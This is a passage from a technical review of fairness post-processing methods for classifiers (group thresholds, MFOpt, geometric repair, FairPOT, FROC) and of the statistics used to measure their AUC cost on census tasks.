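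| Groups and method | Accuracy | Demographic parity gap | Equalized odds gap | Predictive parity gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Two groups (men and women)** | | | | |
| No adjustment | 0.79 | 0.17 | 0.14 | 0.05 |
| Xian and Zhao, demographic parity | 0.78 | 0.05 | 0.04 | 0.14 |
| Xian and Zhao, equalized odds | 0.78 | 0.10 | 0.03 | 0.10 |
| Jiang and Dobriban, all three | 0.75 | 0.05 | 0.05 | 0.05 |
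| MFOpt, all three | 0.74 | 0.20 | 0.15 | 0.06 |
| **Five racial groups** | | | | |
| No adjustment | 0.79 | 0.25 | 0.24 | 0.23 |
| Xian and Zhao, demographic parity | 0.78 | 0.06 | 0.09 | 0.35 |
| Xian and Zhao, equalized odds | 0.78 | 0.12 | 0.06 | 0.33 |
| Jiang and Dobriban, all three | 0.69 | 0.05 | 0.05 | 0.07 |

Separate thresholds for each group cut the demographic parity gap between the five racial groups by about three quarters and lowered accuracy by about one percentage point. Accuracy is reported to only two decimals, so the true loss could be between almost zero and two points. A separate run targeted only the TPR gap, with a tolerance of 0.10, and reduced it from 0.25 to 0.11 with no visible loss of accuracy.

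The loss is small partly because the thresholds mostly affect borderline cases. If a score of 0.45 means a 45% chance of a positive label, changing that person's decision from no to yes raises the chance of a mistake from 45% to 55%. For someone with a score of 0.10, the same change would raise it from 10% to 90%. Cruz and Hardt proved that if scores have this meaning in every group, the most accurate threshold is the same for every group, and is 0.5 when both kinds of mistake count equally. The loss therefore grows as the thresholds move away from that threshold.

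Xian and Zhao's method isn't designed to control predictive parity, and with five groups the predictive parity gap grew from 0.23 to about 0.35. Controlling all three gaps at once lowered accuracy by four points with two groups and by ten with five. Jiang and Dobriban also calculated the best achievable rates using the test data itself, and accuracy was still 0.75 with two groups and 0.69 with five. Most of the extra loss therefore comes from requiring conditions that conflict when base rates differ, rather than from the choice of algorithm.

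MFOpt lost about five points of accuracy here, and the demographic parity gap grew from 0.17 to 0.20. Jiang and Dobriban reduced the method to yes-or-no decisions, with two bins per group, and blame its fixed cut at each group's median score. This can't be the whole explanation, because cutting each group at its own median would select half of each and leave no demographic parity gap at the start. They also had to rescale some of the solver's output into valid probabilities, which may have disturbed the solution. The result is a reason for caution about using MFOpt for yes-or-no decisions, but weak evidence about how it performs with many bins, which is how its designers used it to measure AUC.

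The five-group figures aren't directly comparable with the gap of 0.38 that Cruz and Hardt found on the same task. Cruz and Hardt used a different type of model and kept "some other race alone" as its own group. Jiang and Dobriban merged that group with people of two or more races, which may have hidden part of the gap.

### When group membership is unavailable

An agency may not know each person's group, or may not be allowed to use it. Xian and Zhao handle this case by predicting the group from the person's other features and blending the thresholds:

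Threshold for a person = Σ (predicted chance of belonging to group g) × (threshold for group g)

If the thresholds are 0.50 for group A and 0.40 for group B, someone with a predicted 70% chance of belonging to A and a 30% chance of belonging to B gets a threshold of 0.47, the average weighted by those probabilities. This formula is for demographic parity. Equalized odds also depends on the true label, which nobody knows at decision time, so the method has to predict group and label together.

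Xian and Zhao proved that errors in the group predictions can make the gap exceed the tolerance α by up to ε, a measure of how far these predictions are from the ideal ones. The worst-case loss of accuracy grows in proportion to ε / (α + ε). With ε at 0.02, lowering the tolerance from 0.20 to 0.02 raises this fraction from 0.09 to 0.50. Actual losses can be much smaller, but the formula helps explain why accuracy tends to drop faster at small tolerances. Sampling error also contributes, because a strict tolerance makes the method fit chance differences in the data more closely.

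Predicted group probabilities can close the gap without being perfect, as long as they are right on average among people with the same scores and predictions, a property known as multicalibration. In Xian and Zhao's experiments, which included the income task with five random seeds, recalibrating the predictions often reduced the remaining gap or improved accuracy, though not consistently. Models that used the actual group were generally more accurate and, in most cases, had smaller gaps after post-processing.

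These experiments also qualify Cruz and Hardt's finding, because some in-processing methods were more accurate than post-processing when the group was unavailable, although in most cases they couldn't reduce the gaps as far. The advantage of group thresholds is therefore best established for agencies that know each person's group.

### Why the AUC stays the same

All the losses on ACS tasks in this section are losses of accuracy. Group thresholds change who passes but not anyone's score, so AUC computed on the scores, rather than on the final decisions, does not change, even in the five-group run where accuracy fell by ten points.

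An agency can produce the same decisions by shifting scores instead of thresholds. Lowering group B's threshold from 0.50 to 0.35 leads to the same decisions as adding 0.15 to every score in group B and keeping the threshold at 0.50 for both groups. Unlike a threshold change, a score shift can raise or lower the AUC, as the five-person example in the first section showed.

However, scores shifted to satisfy a fairness condition at one threshold may not satisfy it at others. Xian and Zhao warn that if an agency later moves the common threshold, for example to approve fewer people, it has to redo the post-processing to keep the gap small.

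## Rewriting the scores to narrow gaps at every threshold

Separate thresholds suit an agency that makes one yes-or-no decision at a fixed cut-off, but other users need the scores themselves. *FairPOT* (Liu, Shen and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a hospital where a patient with a risk score of 0.7 may go ahead of one with 0.6, even though both are above the decision threshold. Hsu and colleagues had recommender systems in mind, which combine several scores to rank a list. A new threshold would not change the order in either case.

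Users also typically adjust the threshold while they check whether a model meets their needs, as Kwegyir-Aggrey, Cooper and colleagues (2022) point out in *Repairing Regressors for Fair Binary Classification at Any Decision Threshold*. Suppose an agency shifts group B's scores so that half of each group scores above 0.50. If its budget then shrinks and it raises the threshold to 0.70, it might select 30% of group A but only 15% of group B, because group B's scores lie closer together. If the two groups' scores had the same distribution, their selection rates would match at any threshold.

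### Gaps over the whole score distribution

To measure how far two groups are from this ideal, Kwegyir-Aggrey and colleagues average the gap over all thresholds between 0 and 1:

Average demographic parity gap = average over thresholds of | share of A above the threshold − share of B above it |

If group A scores higher than group B at every percentile, this average is the difference between the groups' mean scores. In general, it equals the Wasserstein-1 distance, which is the smallest average change in scores needed to turn one group's distribution into the other's. For equalized odds, the same calculation uses TPRs and FPRs instead of selection rates.

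The average gap across thresholds can be small even when the gap is large at the threshold that matters. If the gap is 0.50 for thresholds between 0.45 and 0.50 and zero elsewhere, the average is 0.025. The average also depends on how widely the scores spread. Halving every score halves the average gap, even though halving the thresholds as well would produce the same decisions. Kwegyir-Aggrey and colleagues therefore also report the gap at the worst threshold, which rescaling does not change.

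Vummintala, Das and Gujar, in *FROC*, a paper from the 2025 AAAI conference, set a limit that must hold at every threshold:

| TPR in A − TPR in B | + | FPR in A − FPR in B | ≤ ε

Because this adds the two differences instead of taking the larger one, a sum of 0.10 corresponds to an equalized odds gap between 0.05 and 0.10.

### The worst-bin gap and its scale

MFOpt, the method of Hsu and colleagues, uses a different measure. It divides the scores into bins and compares the share of each group that falls in each one:

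Worst-bin gap = largest value over all bins of | share of A in the bin − share of B in the bin |

For equalized odds, the calculation covers positives and negatives separately and takes the larger result. Hsu and colleagues write that they found no identical definition in other work.

The worst-bin gap is on a different scale from the gaps in the previous section, because small differences in many bins can add up. Suppose there are 50 bins, and group A's share is 0.01 higher than group B's in each of the top 25 and 0.01 lower in each of the bottom 25. The worst-bin gap is 0.01, but a threshold at the middle bin edge selects everyone in the top 25 bins, so the selection rates differ by 25 × 0.01 = 0.25. Similar patterns usually occur when one group tends to score higher, because its share is larger in the upper bins and smaller in the lower ones.

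With 50 bins, the largest selection-rate gap at any bin edge can range from half to 25 times the worst-bin gap. It can be smaller because a surplus in one bin may cancel a shortfall in the next. With two bins, the two gaps are equal.

A tolerance that looks strict may therefore allow a large gap in selection rates. If 50 bins each hold 2% of the population and the two groups are the same size, a tolerance of 0.03 would allow each of the top 25 bins to contain 3.5% of group A and 0.5% of group B. A threshold at the median would then select 87.5% of group A and 12.5% of group B.

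The measured gap also depends on the number of bins. Splitting every bin in half roughly halves the differences, so a gap measured with 50 bins isn't comparable with one measured with 10. When Hsu and colleagues compared versions of MFOpt with 25 to 60 bins, they first sorted all the adjusted scores into 100 bins.

### How MFOpt moves people between bins

MFOpt uses each person's score, group and true label to fit the adjustment, but only the score and group to apply it. It can start by dividing the scores into quantile bins, which hold roughly equal numbers of people and so are narrower where many people have similar scores. For each group, it then computes a square table of probabilities for moving between bins. The entry x(g, b→b′) is the probability that a member of group g in bin b moves to bin b′, and the diagonal entries are the probabilities of staying in the same bin.

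The tables should change the scores as little as possible. With N for the number of people, N(g, b) for the number of group g in bin b, and s(b) for the bin's midpoint, MFOpt minimizes the average distance moved:

Σ over g, b and b′ of [N(g, b) / N] × | s(b) − s(b′) | × x(g, b→b′)

subject to:

- **Probabilities:** for each group and starting bin, the entries are between 0 and 1 and add up to 1.
- **Staying put:** at least a fraction 1 − ξ of each bin stays where it is.
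- **Window:** nobody moves w or more bins.
- **Demographic parity:** after the moves, the groups' shares in each bin differ by no more than a tolerance.
- **Equalized odds:** the same holds among positives and among negatives, with its own tolerance.
- **Predictive parity:** the share of positives in each bin differs between groups by no more than a third tolerance.
- **Order:** within each group, the share of positives never falls from one bin to the next higher one.

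The published formula for the probabilities sums the entries over starting bins, which contradicts the explanation beside it. An implementation should sum over destination bins instead.

To compare ways of solving this problem, Hsu and colleagues used 50 bins, a tolerance of 0.03, ξ = 0.5 and w = 13. At least half of the people in each bin therefore stayed there, and nobody moved more than 12 bins. Two groups and 50 bins give 5,000 unknowns, which the limit on moves reduces to 2,188. The number of unknowns does not depend on the number of people in the data, so the method can handle very large datasets.

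The demographic parity and equalized odds constraints are linear. The new share of group g in bin b′ is

Σ over b of x(g, b→b′) × N(g, b) / N(g)

where N(g) is the size of the group. The counts are known, so the formula only multiplies each unknown by a constant. For equalized odds, counts of positives or negatives replace the counts of people. If these were the only fairness constraints and the order rule did not apply, an ordinary linear program would be enough.

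### A three-bin example

The counts below are invented. Group A has 200 people and group B has 100. The bins have midpoints of 0.2, 0.5 and 0.8, and the numbers in brackets are the counts of positives.

| Bin | Group A | Group B before | Group B after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low (0.2) | 40 (8) | 40 (8) | 30 (6) |
| Middle (0.5) | 60 (30) | 30 (15) | 30 (12) |
| High (0.8) | 100 (80) | 30 (24) | 40 (29) |

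Before any moves, the low bin holds 20% of group A and 40% of group B, and the high bin holds 50% of group A and 30% of group B. The worst-bin gap for demographic parity is 0.20. Suppose the tolerance for this gap is 0.10, the other tolerances are too loose to matter, and people can move by only one bin.

Moving group B is cheaper. Changing its share of a bin by 0.10 takes 10 people, while the same change in group A takes 20. The best solution moves 10 members of group B from low to middle and 10 from middle to high, and leaves group A alone. Group B's movement table is:

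| From | To low | To middle | To high |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 0.75 | 0.25 | 0 |
| Middle | 0 | 0.67 | 0.33 |
| High | 0 | 0 | 1 |

The average movement is (10 × 0.3 + 10 × 0.3) / 300 = 0.02. Moving 10 people directly from low to high would give the same average, but is not possible within the window.

The method moves people without using their labels, so each group of movers has, on average, the same share of positives as the bin it leaves. Two of the 10 people leaving the low bin and five of the 10 leaving the middle bin are positives. These numbers give the last column of the first table.

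The demographic parity gap is now 0.10 in the low and high bins and zero in the middle one. The worst-bin gap for equalized odds falls from 0.21 to 0.06, although the tolerance did not require it. Predictive parity gets worse. In every bin, the two groups originally had the same share of positives, but the middle bin is now 50% positive in group A and 40% positive in group B. The AUC of the binned scores falls from 0.767 to 0.753.

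As in this example, the optimal solution tends to change the smaller group's scores more, because the constraints compare shares of each group while the objective counts people.

### Predictive parity and the integer program

If the tolerance for predictive parity were 0.08, the solution above would fail, and no moves within group B alone could meet the tolerance. MFOpt would also have to move some of group A, for instance by swapping a few people between its low and middle bins. The predictive parity constraint makes the problem much harder to solve. In group B's middle bin, the share of positives is 12/30, and both numbers depend on the movement probabilities. Comparing this fraction with group A's and clearing the denominators therefore multiplies these unknown probabilities together. The order rule has the same effect.

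Such a problem is non-convex, so a solver that improves its answer step by step can stop at one that is better than its close neighbors but not the best overall. Hsu and colleagues avoid this by turning the problem into a mixed-integer linear program, in which all the formulas are linear but some unknowns must be whole numbers. They do this in several steps:

1. **Fewer products.** They introduce two unknowns for each group and destination bin: v, the number of people in it, and t, its share of positives. The only remaining products are t × v, which must equal the number of positives. With two groups and 50 bins, there are 100 of these. Clearing the fractions directly would make the number of products grow with the cube of the number of bins.
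2. **Narrower ranges.** They solve small linear programs, without the non-linear constraints, to find the lowest and highest possible values of every t and v. If one of these programs has no solution, neither does the full problem.
3. **Binary digits.** They write values within these ranges as sums of binary fractions, such as 0.625 = ½ + ⅛, where each digit is an unknown equal to 0 or 1. The product of two digits is 1 only if both are 1, which linear inequalities can express. A precision of 0.00001 of the range takes 17 digits.

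A solver can then use branch and bound, which tries fixing some digits at 0 or 1, calculates the best result each choice could lead to, and discards choices that can't beat the best solution found so far. This also gives a lower limit on the movement required. The optimality gap is the difference between the best solution's movement and this limit, as a percentage of that solution's movement. A gap of 5% means that no valid solution can reduce the movement by more than 5%.

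Hsu and colleagues gave the solver 10 minutes for each of 10 trials per task. The average optimality gap was about 11% on the income task, 8% on public coverage and 3% or less on the other four tasks. A standard step-by-step solver had gaps of 3% to 5% on those four tasks but 80% on public coverage. It often failed to converge on public coverage, leaving solutions that satisfied demographic parity and equalized odds but badly violated predictive parity.

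These percentages measure how far scores moved, not how much AUC changed. Moving someone's score by 0.02 can reorder many pairs if thousands of people have similar scores, while moving it by 0.10 across a range with no other scores reorders none. Hsu and colleagues considered maximizing AUC directly, but its formula contains products of unknowns, and they found good solutions harder to reach. MFOpt therefore doesn't guarantee the smallest possible AUC loss.

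Most of their reported objective values are between 1 and 2.5, but the average movement can't exceed 1 when scores run from 0 to 1. They must have measured distance in another unit, perhaps bins or percentage points.

### Turning new bins into new scores

The movement tables assign people to bins, but ranking people requires individual scores. The simplest approach is to draw each person's new bin at random from the probabilities in the table, which leaves everyone in a bin tied. Hsu and colleagues recommend keeping each person's relative position within the bin. For example, a score of 0.43 is three quarters of the way through a bin from 0.40 to 0.44. If the person moves to a bin from 0.50 to 0.58, the new score is 0.56. This preserves the order of people who move from the same old bin to the same new one.

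A user who wants to avoid random draws can average the possible new scores. If the person above has a 70% chance of staying and a 30% chance of moving, the average is 0.7 × 0.43 + 0.3 × 0.56 = 0.469. But the constraints control how many people land in each bin when the draws are random. Averaging gives everyone in the starting bin a score near 0.469, so the adjusted scores may no longer meet the tolerances.

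The adjusted scores are also harder to read as probabilities. MFOpt's predictive parity constraint requires each bin to have similar shares of positives in both groups, but it doesn't require those shares to match the bin's score. A bin with a midpoint of 0.8 could contain 60% positives in each group. Hsu and colleagues cite this difference in definition as a reason their results don't contradict Kleinberg and colleagues' impossibility theorem, which assumes that scores match the share of positives.

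Users control the trade-off by setting the three tolerances. To show the options, Hsu and colleagues tried seven values of each, or 343 combinations, and kept the solutions that no other solution beat on every measure. They used the step-by-step solver because the exact one would have taken too long. In one example, letting the demographic parity gap grow from 0.012 to 0.015 cut the predictive parity gap from 0.012 to 0.007 and the equalized odds gap from 0.018 to 0.012.

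### Moving both groups part of the way

Other methods replace the three tolerances with a single setting.

| Method | Whose scores change | What it tries to narrow | Setting |
|---|---|---|---|
| Geometric repair, Kwegyir-Aggrey and colleagues | Both groups | Average gap over all thresholds | How far each score moves |
| FairPOT, Liu and colleagues | Top scorers in one group | Gap in ranking across groups | Share of the group that moves |
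| FROC, Vummintala and colleagues | Group with the higher ROC curve | Sum of TPR and FPR differences at each threshold | Largest sum allowed |

Geometric repair finds each person's percentile within their own group. It then sets a target score by averaging the two groups' scores at that percentile, weighted by each group's share of the population. Suppose group A makes up 70% of the population and has a median score of 0.60, while group B has a median of 0.40. The target for both medians is 0.7 × 0.60 + 0.3 × 0.40 = 0.54. If everyone's score moved to its target, the two groups' distributions would be identical.

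The setting λ determines how much of this distance each score covers:

New score = (1 − λ) × old score + λ × target score

At λ = 0.5, the medians move to 0.57 and 0.47, which halves the difference between them from 0.20 to 0.10. Kwegyir-Aggrey and colleagues proved that the average demographic parity gap always shrinks to 1 − λ times its original size, and that no other adjustment reaches the same gap with a smaller average change in scores. As with MFOpt, this guarantee applies to the change in scores rather than to AUC. The adjustment preserves the order of scores within each group.

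Equalized odds needs a different λ because, when base rates differ, matching the full distributions can overshoot, as in the previous section's example, where equal selection rates gave group B the higher TPR. Kwegyir-Aggrey and colleagues proved that the average gap in TPR or FPR is a convex function of λ, so a simple search can find its lowest value. The gap is convex because each score changes linearly with λ. The score difference between two positives at the same percentile of their groups can therefore shrink to zero and grow again, but cannot rise and then fall. The sum of the TPR and FPR gaps is also convex.

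The method finds the best λ by estimating the gap on labeled data at randomly chosen thresholds. Kwegyir-Aggrey and colleagues used 100 thresholds. For a logistic regression on the income task with racial groups, the best λ was about 0.73 for TPR and 0.75 for equalized odds. The search finds the smallest gap that this family of adjustments can reach, which may not be zero. For demographic parity, the method needs no labels because setting λ to 1 closes the gap.

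The theory assumes that scores have a continuous distribution. If a quarter of a group shares one score, those people have no distinct percentiles, and a fixed rule has to give them all the same new score. The match is then only approximate unless the user breaks the ties at random.

### Moving only part of one group

FairPOT is designed for ranking. It narrows the xAUC disparity, which compares how often each group's positives outscore the other group's negatives:

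xAUC disparity = | P(A's positive outscores B's negative) − P(B's positive outscores A's negative) |

The disadvantaged group is the one whose positives score higher less often in these comparisons. FairPOT changes only the top λ share of that group's scores. It matches them to the other group's scores so that the total squared change is as small as possible, which amounts to matching percentiles when the groups are the same size. If λ is 0.2 and group B is disadvantaged, someone at group B's 90th percentile receives the score at group A's 90th percentile, while someone at group B's 70th percentile keeps their old score. For people outside the training data, the method interpolates between the nearest scores in the training data.

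Liu and colleagues start with the highest scores in group B because people with high scores are more likely to be positives. Raising these scores helps group B's positives outrank group A's negatives, while raising all of group B's scores would also lift its negatives. They tried 11 values of λ from 0 to 1 and kept the results that no other value beat on both AUC and disparity. Because they made this selection on the test data, a user who chose λ the same way would need fresh data to check the result.

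A small xAUC disparity doesn't imply a small equalized odds gap. Suppose group A's positives all score 0.9 and its negatives 0.1, while group B's positives score 0.7 and its negatives 0.3. Every positive scores higher than every negative, so the disparity is zero. But at a threshold of 0.8, the classifier selects all of group A's positives and none of group B's.

Moving only part of a group's scores can also change the ranking within the group. The disadvantaged group sometimes has the higher scores, and matching then lowers them. If FairPOT lowers one person's score from 0.62 to 0.50 but leaves another's at 0.58 because it is just below the cut-off, their ranking reverses. Geometric repair avoids this problem because it moves every score.

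Liu and colleagues also offer a version for users who act only on the highest scores. In their example, doctors screening for a disease that affects 3% of patients might concentrate on the top 10% of scores. This version measures AUC and disparity only within that top fraction and adjusts only those scores.

### FROC and the least AUC loss

FROC works on each group's ROC curve instead of its score distribution. It assumes that one group's curve lies mostly above the other's. Randomizing decisions can lower a curve but generally can't raise it, so FROC leaves the lower curve unchanged and brings the higher one down. In Vummintala and colleagues' tests on the Adult income data, the women's curve was above the men's, so closing the gap means making worse predictions about women without improving those about men.

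The method measures each group's FPR and TPR at k evenly spaced thresholds and joins the points with straight lines. Around each point on the lower curve, it draws a diamond containing every pair of rates whose FPR and TPR differences from that point add up to no more than ε. It then moves the matching point on the higher curve to the edge of the diamond:

- If the higher curve crosses the diamond's edge, the point slides along the curve to a crossing.
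- If the curve passes entirely above the diamond, the point moves to the top or left corner, whichever removes less area.
- If the point already lies below the lower curve and the higher curve doesn't cross the diamond, it stays where it is.

Suppose that at one threshold the lower curve has an FPR of 0.20 and a TPR of 0.60, and the higher curve has an FPR of 0.225 and a TPR of 0.85. The differences add up to 0.275, while ε is 0.10. If the higher curve passes above the diamond, one option is the diamond's top corner, with an FPR of 0.20 and a TPR of 0.70. FROC can reach this point by keeping the original decision for a random 80% of the higher group, accepting 2% regardless of score and rejecting the other 18%. Since the method sets these chances separately for each threshold, someone could pass a strict threshold and fail a looser one unless the user coordinates the random draws.

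Vummintala and colleagues' main theorem states that, under certain conditions, FROC gives the highest AUC of any randomized adjustment of the same scores that keeps the sum of differences within ε at every threshold. The conditions are:

- The ROC curves consist of straight segments.
- At each threshold, the higher group's FPR lies between the lower group's FPRs at the two neighboring thresholds.
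- The higher curve crosses the edge of each diamond at most twice.

Real curves satisfy the first condition only approximately. Joining the points with straight lines lowers the AUC by at most u × u′ / (2k), where u and u′ are the fastest rates at which the TPR and FPR change with the threshold. If both rates are 2 and there are 100 thresholds, the loss is at most 0.02. Using more thresholds reduces this loss but makes the second condition harder to meet. With 100 thresholds, neighboring FPRs are about 0.01 apart on average, so the two groups must already have almost the same FPR at each threshold. The groups in the first section's example, with FPRs of 0.20 and 0.053, would not meet this condition. FROC still keeps the differences within ε when the conditions fail, but the theorem no longer applies.

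The proofs in the extended version of Vummintala and colleagues' paper raise two further doubts about what the theorem guarantees. First, the proofs measure the loss as the reduction in area under the higher group's own ROC curve. The AUC for the whole population also counts pairs with one person from each group, so it could fall by a different amount. Second, the proofs calculate the area lost at each point as if its neighbors stayed in place, but FROC may move them too, so the best move for each point may not produce the best curve overall.

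For more than two groups, FROC starts with the second-lowest curve and works upward, bringing each curve close to the one below it. Vummintala and colleagues leave open whether this loses the least AUC. The differences can also add up, so if each of four curves is within 0.05 of the next, the highest and lowest could still be 0.15 apart.

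## Measuring the AUC change over repeated train-test splits

The guarantees for MFOpt and FROC don't give the AUC loss for people outside the training data, so researchers measure it by experiment. They fit the model and the adjustment on one part of the data, compare the AUC of the original and adjusted scores on the rest, and repeat with new random splits. MFOpt's losses on census tasks are all below 0.001, so normally negligible details can change the result.

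### One trial, step by step

Hsu and colleagues ran 20 trials for each census task. In each trial they did the following:

1. **Split.** Divide the records at random, typically with 60% for training and 40% for testing.
2. **Train.** Fit random forests, which average the predictions of many decision trees, with a grid of different settings. The best one is the base model.
3. **Score and bin.** Score all the records and sort the scores into 50 bins.
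4. **Set the target.** Measure the base model's gaps and set each of MFOpt's tolerances to half the corresponding gap.
5. **Fit the adjustment.** Solve for the movement tables on the training records.
6. **Compare.** Calculate the AUC and the gaps on the test records, before and after the adjustment.

The tolerances apply only to the training records, so the gaps on the test records need not fall by half. On the mobility task, the demographic parity gap fell by about a fifth, from 0.0183 to 0.0149.

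### Fitting the adjustment on fresh scores

Hsu and colleagues fitted MFOpt on the same records that had trained the forest. A forest partly memorizes its training records, so it separates positives from negatives better on those records than on new ones. In a separate experiment on mobility, the adjusted AUC was 0.797 on the training records, compared with 0.741 on the test records in the 20 trials. The two experiments used different tolerances, but MFOpt changes AUC so little that most of this gap probably comes from the forest.

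The movement tables therefore fit a score distribution that differs from the one for new people. This mismatch probably affects the gaps more than the AUC, especially if the forest overfits one group more than the other.

In *When Post-Processing Fairness Constraints Help and When They Harm*, Narla (2026) found signs of this problem with group thresholds. The study covered eight evaluations, including income prediction on ACS data. The demographic parity gap started above 0.2 in 14 combinations of model and dataset, and the thresholds narrowed it in only nine. All five failures reversed when Narla either fitted the thresholds on held-out data or required a minimum group size.

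Holding back a third set of records solves the problem but leaves fewer for training. Benger and Ligett (2026), in *Fair Decisions from Calibrated Scores*, avoided this loss on California's income task. They divided the training records into five parts and scored each part with a model trained on the other four, so no record was scored by a model trained on it. They used these scores to fit the bins for their adjustment, then retrained the model on all the training records and scored the test set.

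### AUC from bins

Hsu and colleagues calculated AUC from the number of positives and negatives in each bin. Everyone in a bin is tied, so the result depends on how much credit a tie receives. The usual definition gives half credit, while Liu and colleagues define AUC with a strict inequality, which gives none. The choice can matter a lot for bins, though it matters little for individual scores with few ties. Hsu and colleagues describe adding up areas from each bin's FPR and the TPR of that bin and all higher ones, which, taken literally, gives ties full credit.

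The three-bin example from the previous section shows the effect:

| Credit for a tie | AUC before | AUC after | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.6382 | 0.6145 | 0.0237 |
| Half | 0.7673 | 0.7532 | 0.0141 |
| Full | 0.8965 | 0.8919 | 0.0046 |

The same adjustment seems to lower the AUC five times as much when ties get no credit as when they get full credit, because it creates more ties between positives and negatives. With 50 equal bins and as many positives as negatives, at most 2% of positive-negative pairs are ties, so switching from half to full credit raises the AUC by at most 0.01. Most of this increase cancels out of the AUC change when the same rule applies before and after the adjustment.

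Comparing the base model's individual scores with the adjusted bins adds the effect of binning to the measured AUC change. Suppose 2% of pairs fall within the same bin, and the individual scores order 52% of those pairs correctly. Binning turns these pairs into ties, which each count as half correct, so the AUC falls by 0.02 × (0.52 − 0.50) = 0.0004. That is more than MFOpt's reported loss on several tasks. The two AUCs should therefore be computed the same way, either from bins or from individual scores.

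Hsu and colleagues also tested how the number of bins affects AUC, using individual scores and one split of the national income data with over 500,000 people on each side. The AUC after adjustment rose from 0.8712 with 25 bins to 0.8743 with 50, then leveled off. They report error margins of 0.0001 or less, but these cover only the random draws that assign people to new bins, so a different split could have changed the AUC by more.

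### One random reassignment or the expected one

Expected assignment divides the test people in each bin among the new bins in proportion to the probabilities in MFOpt's movement tables, instead of drawing each person's new bin at random. Hsu and colleagues used random draws to compare MFOpt with other methods, but switched to expected assignment for the 20-trial results because they thought a single draw per split might not reflect average performance.

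Computing AUC from expected assignments gives exactly its average over all possible draws. AUC compares each positive with each negative, and the two people's draws are independent, so the chance that the positive lands in a higher bin depends only on their two sets of probabilities. Averaging these chances over all pairs, with half credit for ties, gives the AUC of the expected counts.

This does not hold for the gaps. In the three-bin example, each of the 40 members of group B in the low bin has a 25% chance of moving up. On average 10 people move, with a standard deviation of about 2.7 people, or 2.7% of the group. A solution that just meets a tolerance of 0.10 could easily have a gap of 0.12 or 0.13 after one draw. Favorable and unfavorable draws don't cancel because the worst-bin gap is the largest absolute difference, so its average over many draws is at least as large as the gap under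 expected assignment. An agency that assigns people at random will tend to see larger gaps than the 20-trial results suggest, especially if its groups are small.

Results can also vary because software makes random draws that researchers don't know about. Narla fixed the random seed of every classifier, but the results still changed between identical runs because the `predict` function of ThresholdOptimizer, Fairlearn's tool for group thresholds, makes its own random draws. Setting a seed in all 22 calls to this function made the results repeatable. But a repeatable result can still come from a single lucky draw, so it's better to average over many draws or calculate the expected result.

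### AUC wrongly computed from decisions

Standard software will calculate an "AUC" from a column of yes-or-no decisions without an error message. As the first section explained, the result is ½ · (1 + TPR − FPR). With a TPR of 0.70 and an FPR of 0.15, the result is 0.775, regardless of the AUC of the underlying scores. The ROC curve of those scores must pass through the point (0.15, 0.70), but the area under it could be anywhere from 0.595 to 0.955.

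The figure of 0.775 is valid as a balanced classification rate, which is the average of the TPR and the true negative rate, here (0.70 + 0.85) / 2. Friedler, Scheidegger and colleagues (2018) use this term in *A comparative study of fairness-enhancing interventions in machine learning*.

The mistake is most misleading with group thresholds. If new thresholds change the TPR to 0.68 and the FPR to 0.16, the figure falls from 0.775 to 0.760. A researcher might report an AUC loss of 0.015, although the scores have not changed and the true loss is zero.

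### Why the differences must be paired

On the travel time task, the base model's average AUC was 0.7439 and MFOpt's was 0.7437. Both had a standard deviation of 0.0039 across trials, about 20 times the difference between the averages, so the loss could easily look like noise.

However, most of that spread comes from the splits. Some test sets happen to contain more people who are easy to classify, which raises both AUCs together. The invented results below have the same averages and spreads as the travel time figures:

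| Split | Base AUC | Adjusted AUC | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.7390 | 0.7388 | 0.0002 |
| 2 | 0.7417 | 0.7416 | 0.0001 |
| 3 | 0.7437 | 0.7434 | 0.0003 |
| 4 | 0.7460 | 0.7458 | 0.0002 |
| 5 | 0.7491 | 0.7489 | 0.0002 |
| Standard deviation | 0.0039 | 0.0039 | 0.00007 |

The adjusted scores have a lower AUC on every split, and the losses vary far less than the AUCs do. A test that ignores the pairing and treats the two sets of results as unrelated samples can be good enough for large effects, but it would miss a loss of 0.0002. One such test is the Mann-Whitney U test, which *Can Ensembling Pre-processing Algorithms Lead to Better Machine Learning Fairness?* (2022) uses to compare results from ten random splits.

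Hsu and colleagues used a paired test. They report the separate standard deviations of the two AUCs but not the standard deviation of the differences. Without it, readers can't judge how precise the measured loss in AUC is.

### The signed-rank test and MFOpt's p-values

The Wilcoxon signed-rank test checks whether paired differences tend to have the same sign. It ranks the differences by absolute size and adds up the ranks of those that favor one side. If the adjustment had no effect, each difference would be equally likely to favor either side. With 20 trials there are 2²⁰, or 1,048,576, equally likely patterns of signs. Only one has all 20 differences favoring a given side, so the smallest possible one-sided p-value is 2⁻²⁰, which rounds to 0.000001.

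Hsu and colleagues describe their test's alternative hypothesis backwards. They write that it "favors the base", meaning that the base model is better, but the p-values make sense only if the alternative was that MFOpt is better. The base model's average AUC is higher on every task, and if the test were as described, consistently higher AUCs would give p-values near zero. The printed p-values for AUC are instead all above 0.999. The p-values for the gaps are small, which also fits an alternative favoring MFOpt, because its average gaps are smaller.

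With the direction corrected, the p-values show roughly how many trials gave MFOpt the higher AUC. If none did, the p-value is exactly 1. If only the trial with the smallest AUC difference did, the p-value is 1 − 2⁻²⁰, which prints as 0.999999. The other counts below come from the same calculation, assuming no trials were tied.

| Task | Printed p-value for AUC | Rank total of MFOpt's wins | Trials won by the base model |
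|---|---|---|---|
| Income, poverty, public coverage | 1.000000 | 0 | 20 |
| Travel time | 0.999999 | 1 | 19 |
| Health insurance | 0.999916 | 14 | 16 to 19 |
| Mobility | 0.999284 | 25 | 14 to 18 |

MFOpt caused a consistent but tiny AUC loss, at most 0.0008 on average. The reported p-values above 0.05 don't rule out this loss, because the tests weren't testing for one. Testing for a loss would give p-values of about 0.0008 on mobility, 0.0001 on health insurance, and 0.000002 or less on the other four tasks.

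The demographic parity and equalized odds gaps also changed consistently. Nine of the 12 p-values are 0.000001, so MFOpt had the smaller gap in all 20 trials in those nine comparisons. The largest p-value was 0.0086, for demographic parity on mobility.

### Repeated splits share data

These p-values are calculated as if the 20 trials were independent, but the trials all reuse the same census records. With a 60/40 split, any two training sets share on average 60% of their records, and any two test sets share 40%. Any unusual people in the sample will therefore influence many of the trials.

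The usual standard error of an average over J trials is s / √J, where s is the standard deviation of the differences. It shrinks toward zero as a researcher adds splits, even though the splits add no new people. Nadeau and Bengio (2003), in *Inference for the Generalization Error*, proposed a larger one:

Corrected standard error = s × √(1/J + test size / training size)

The second term doesn't shrink as the number of trials, J, grows. It comes from assuming that the correlation between trials equals the share of records in the test set, which is a rule of thumb. With 20 trials and a 60/40 split, the corrected standard error is 3.8 times the usual one.

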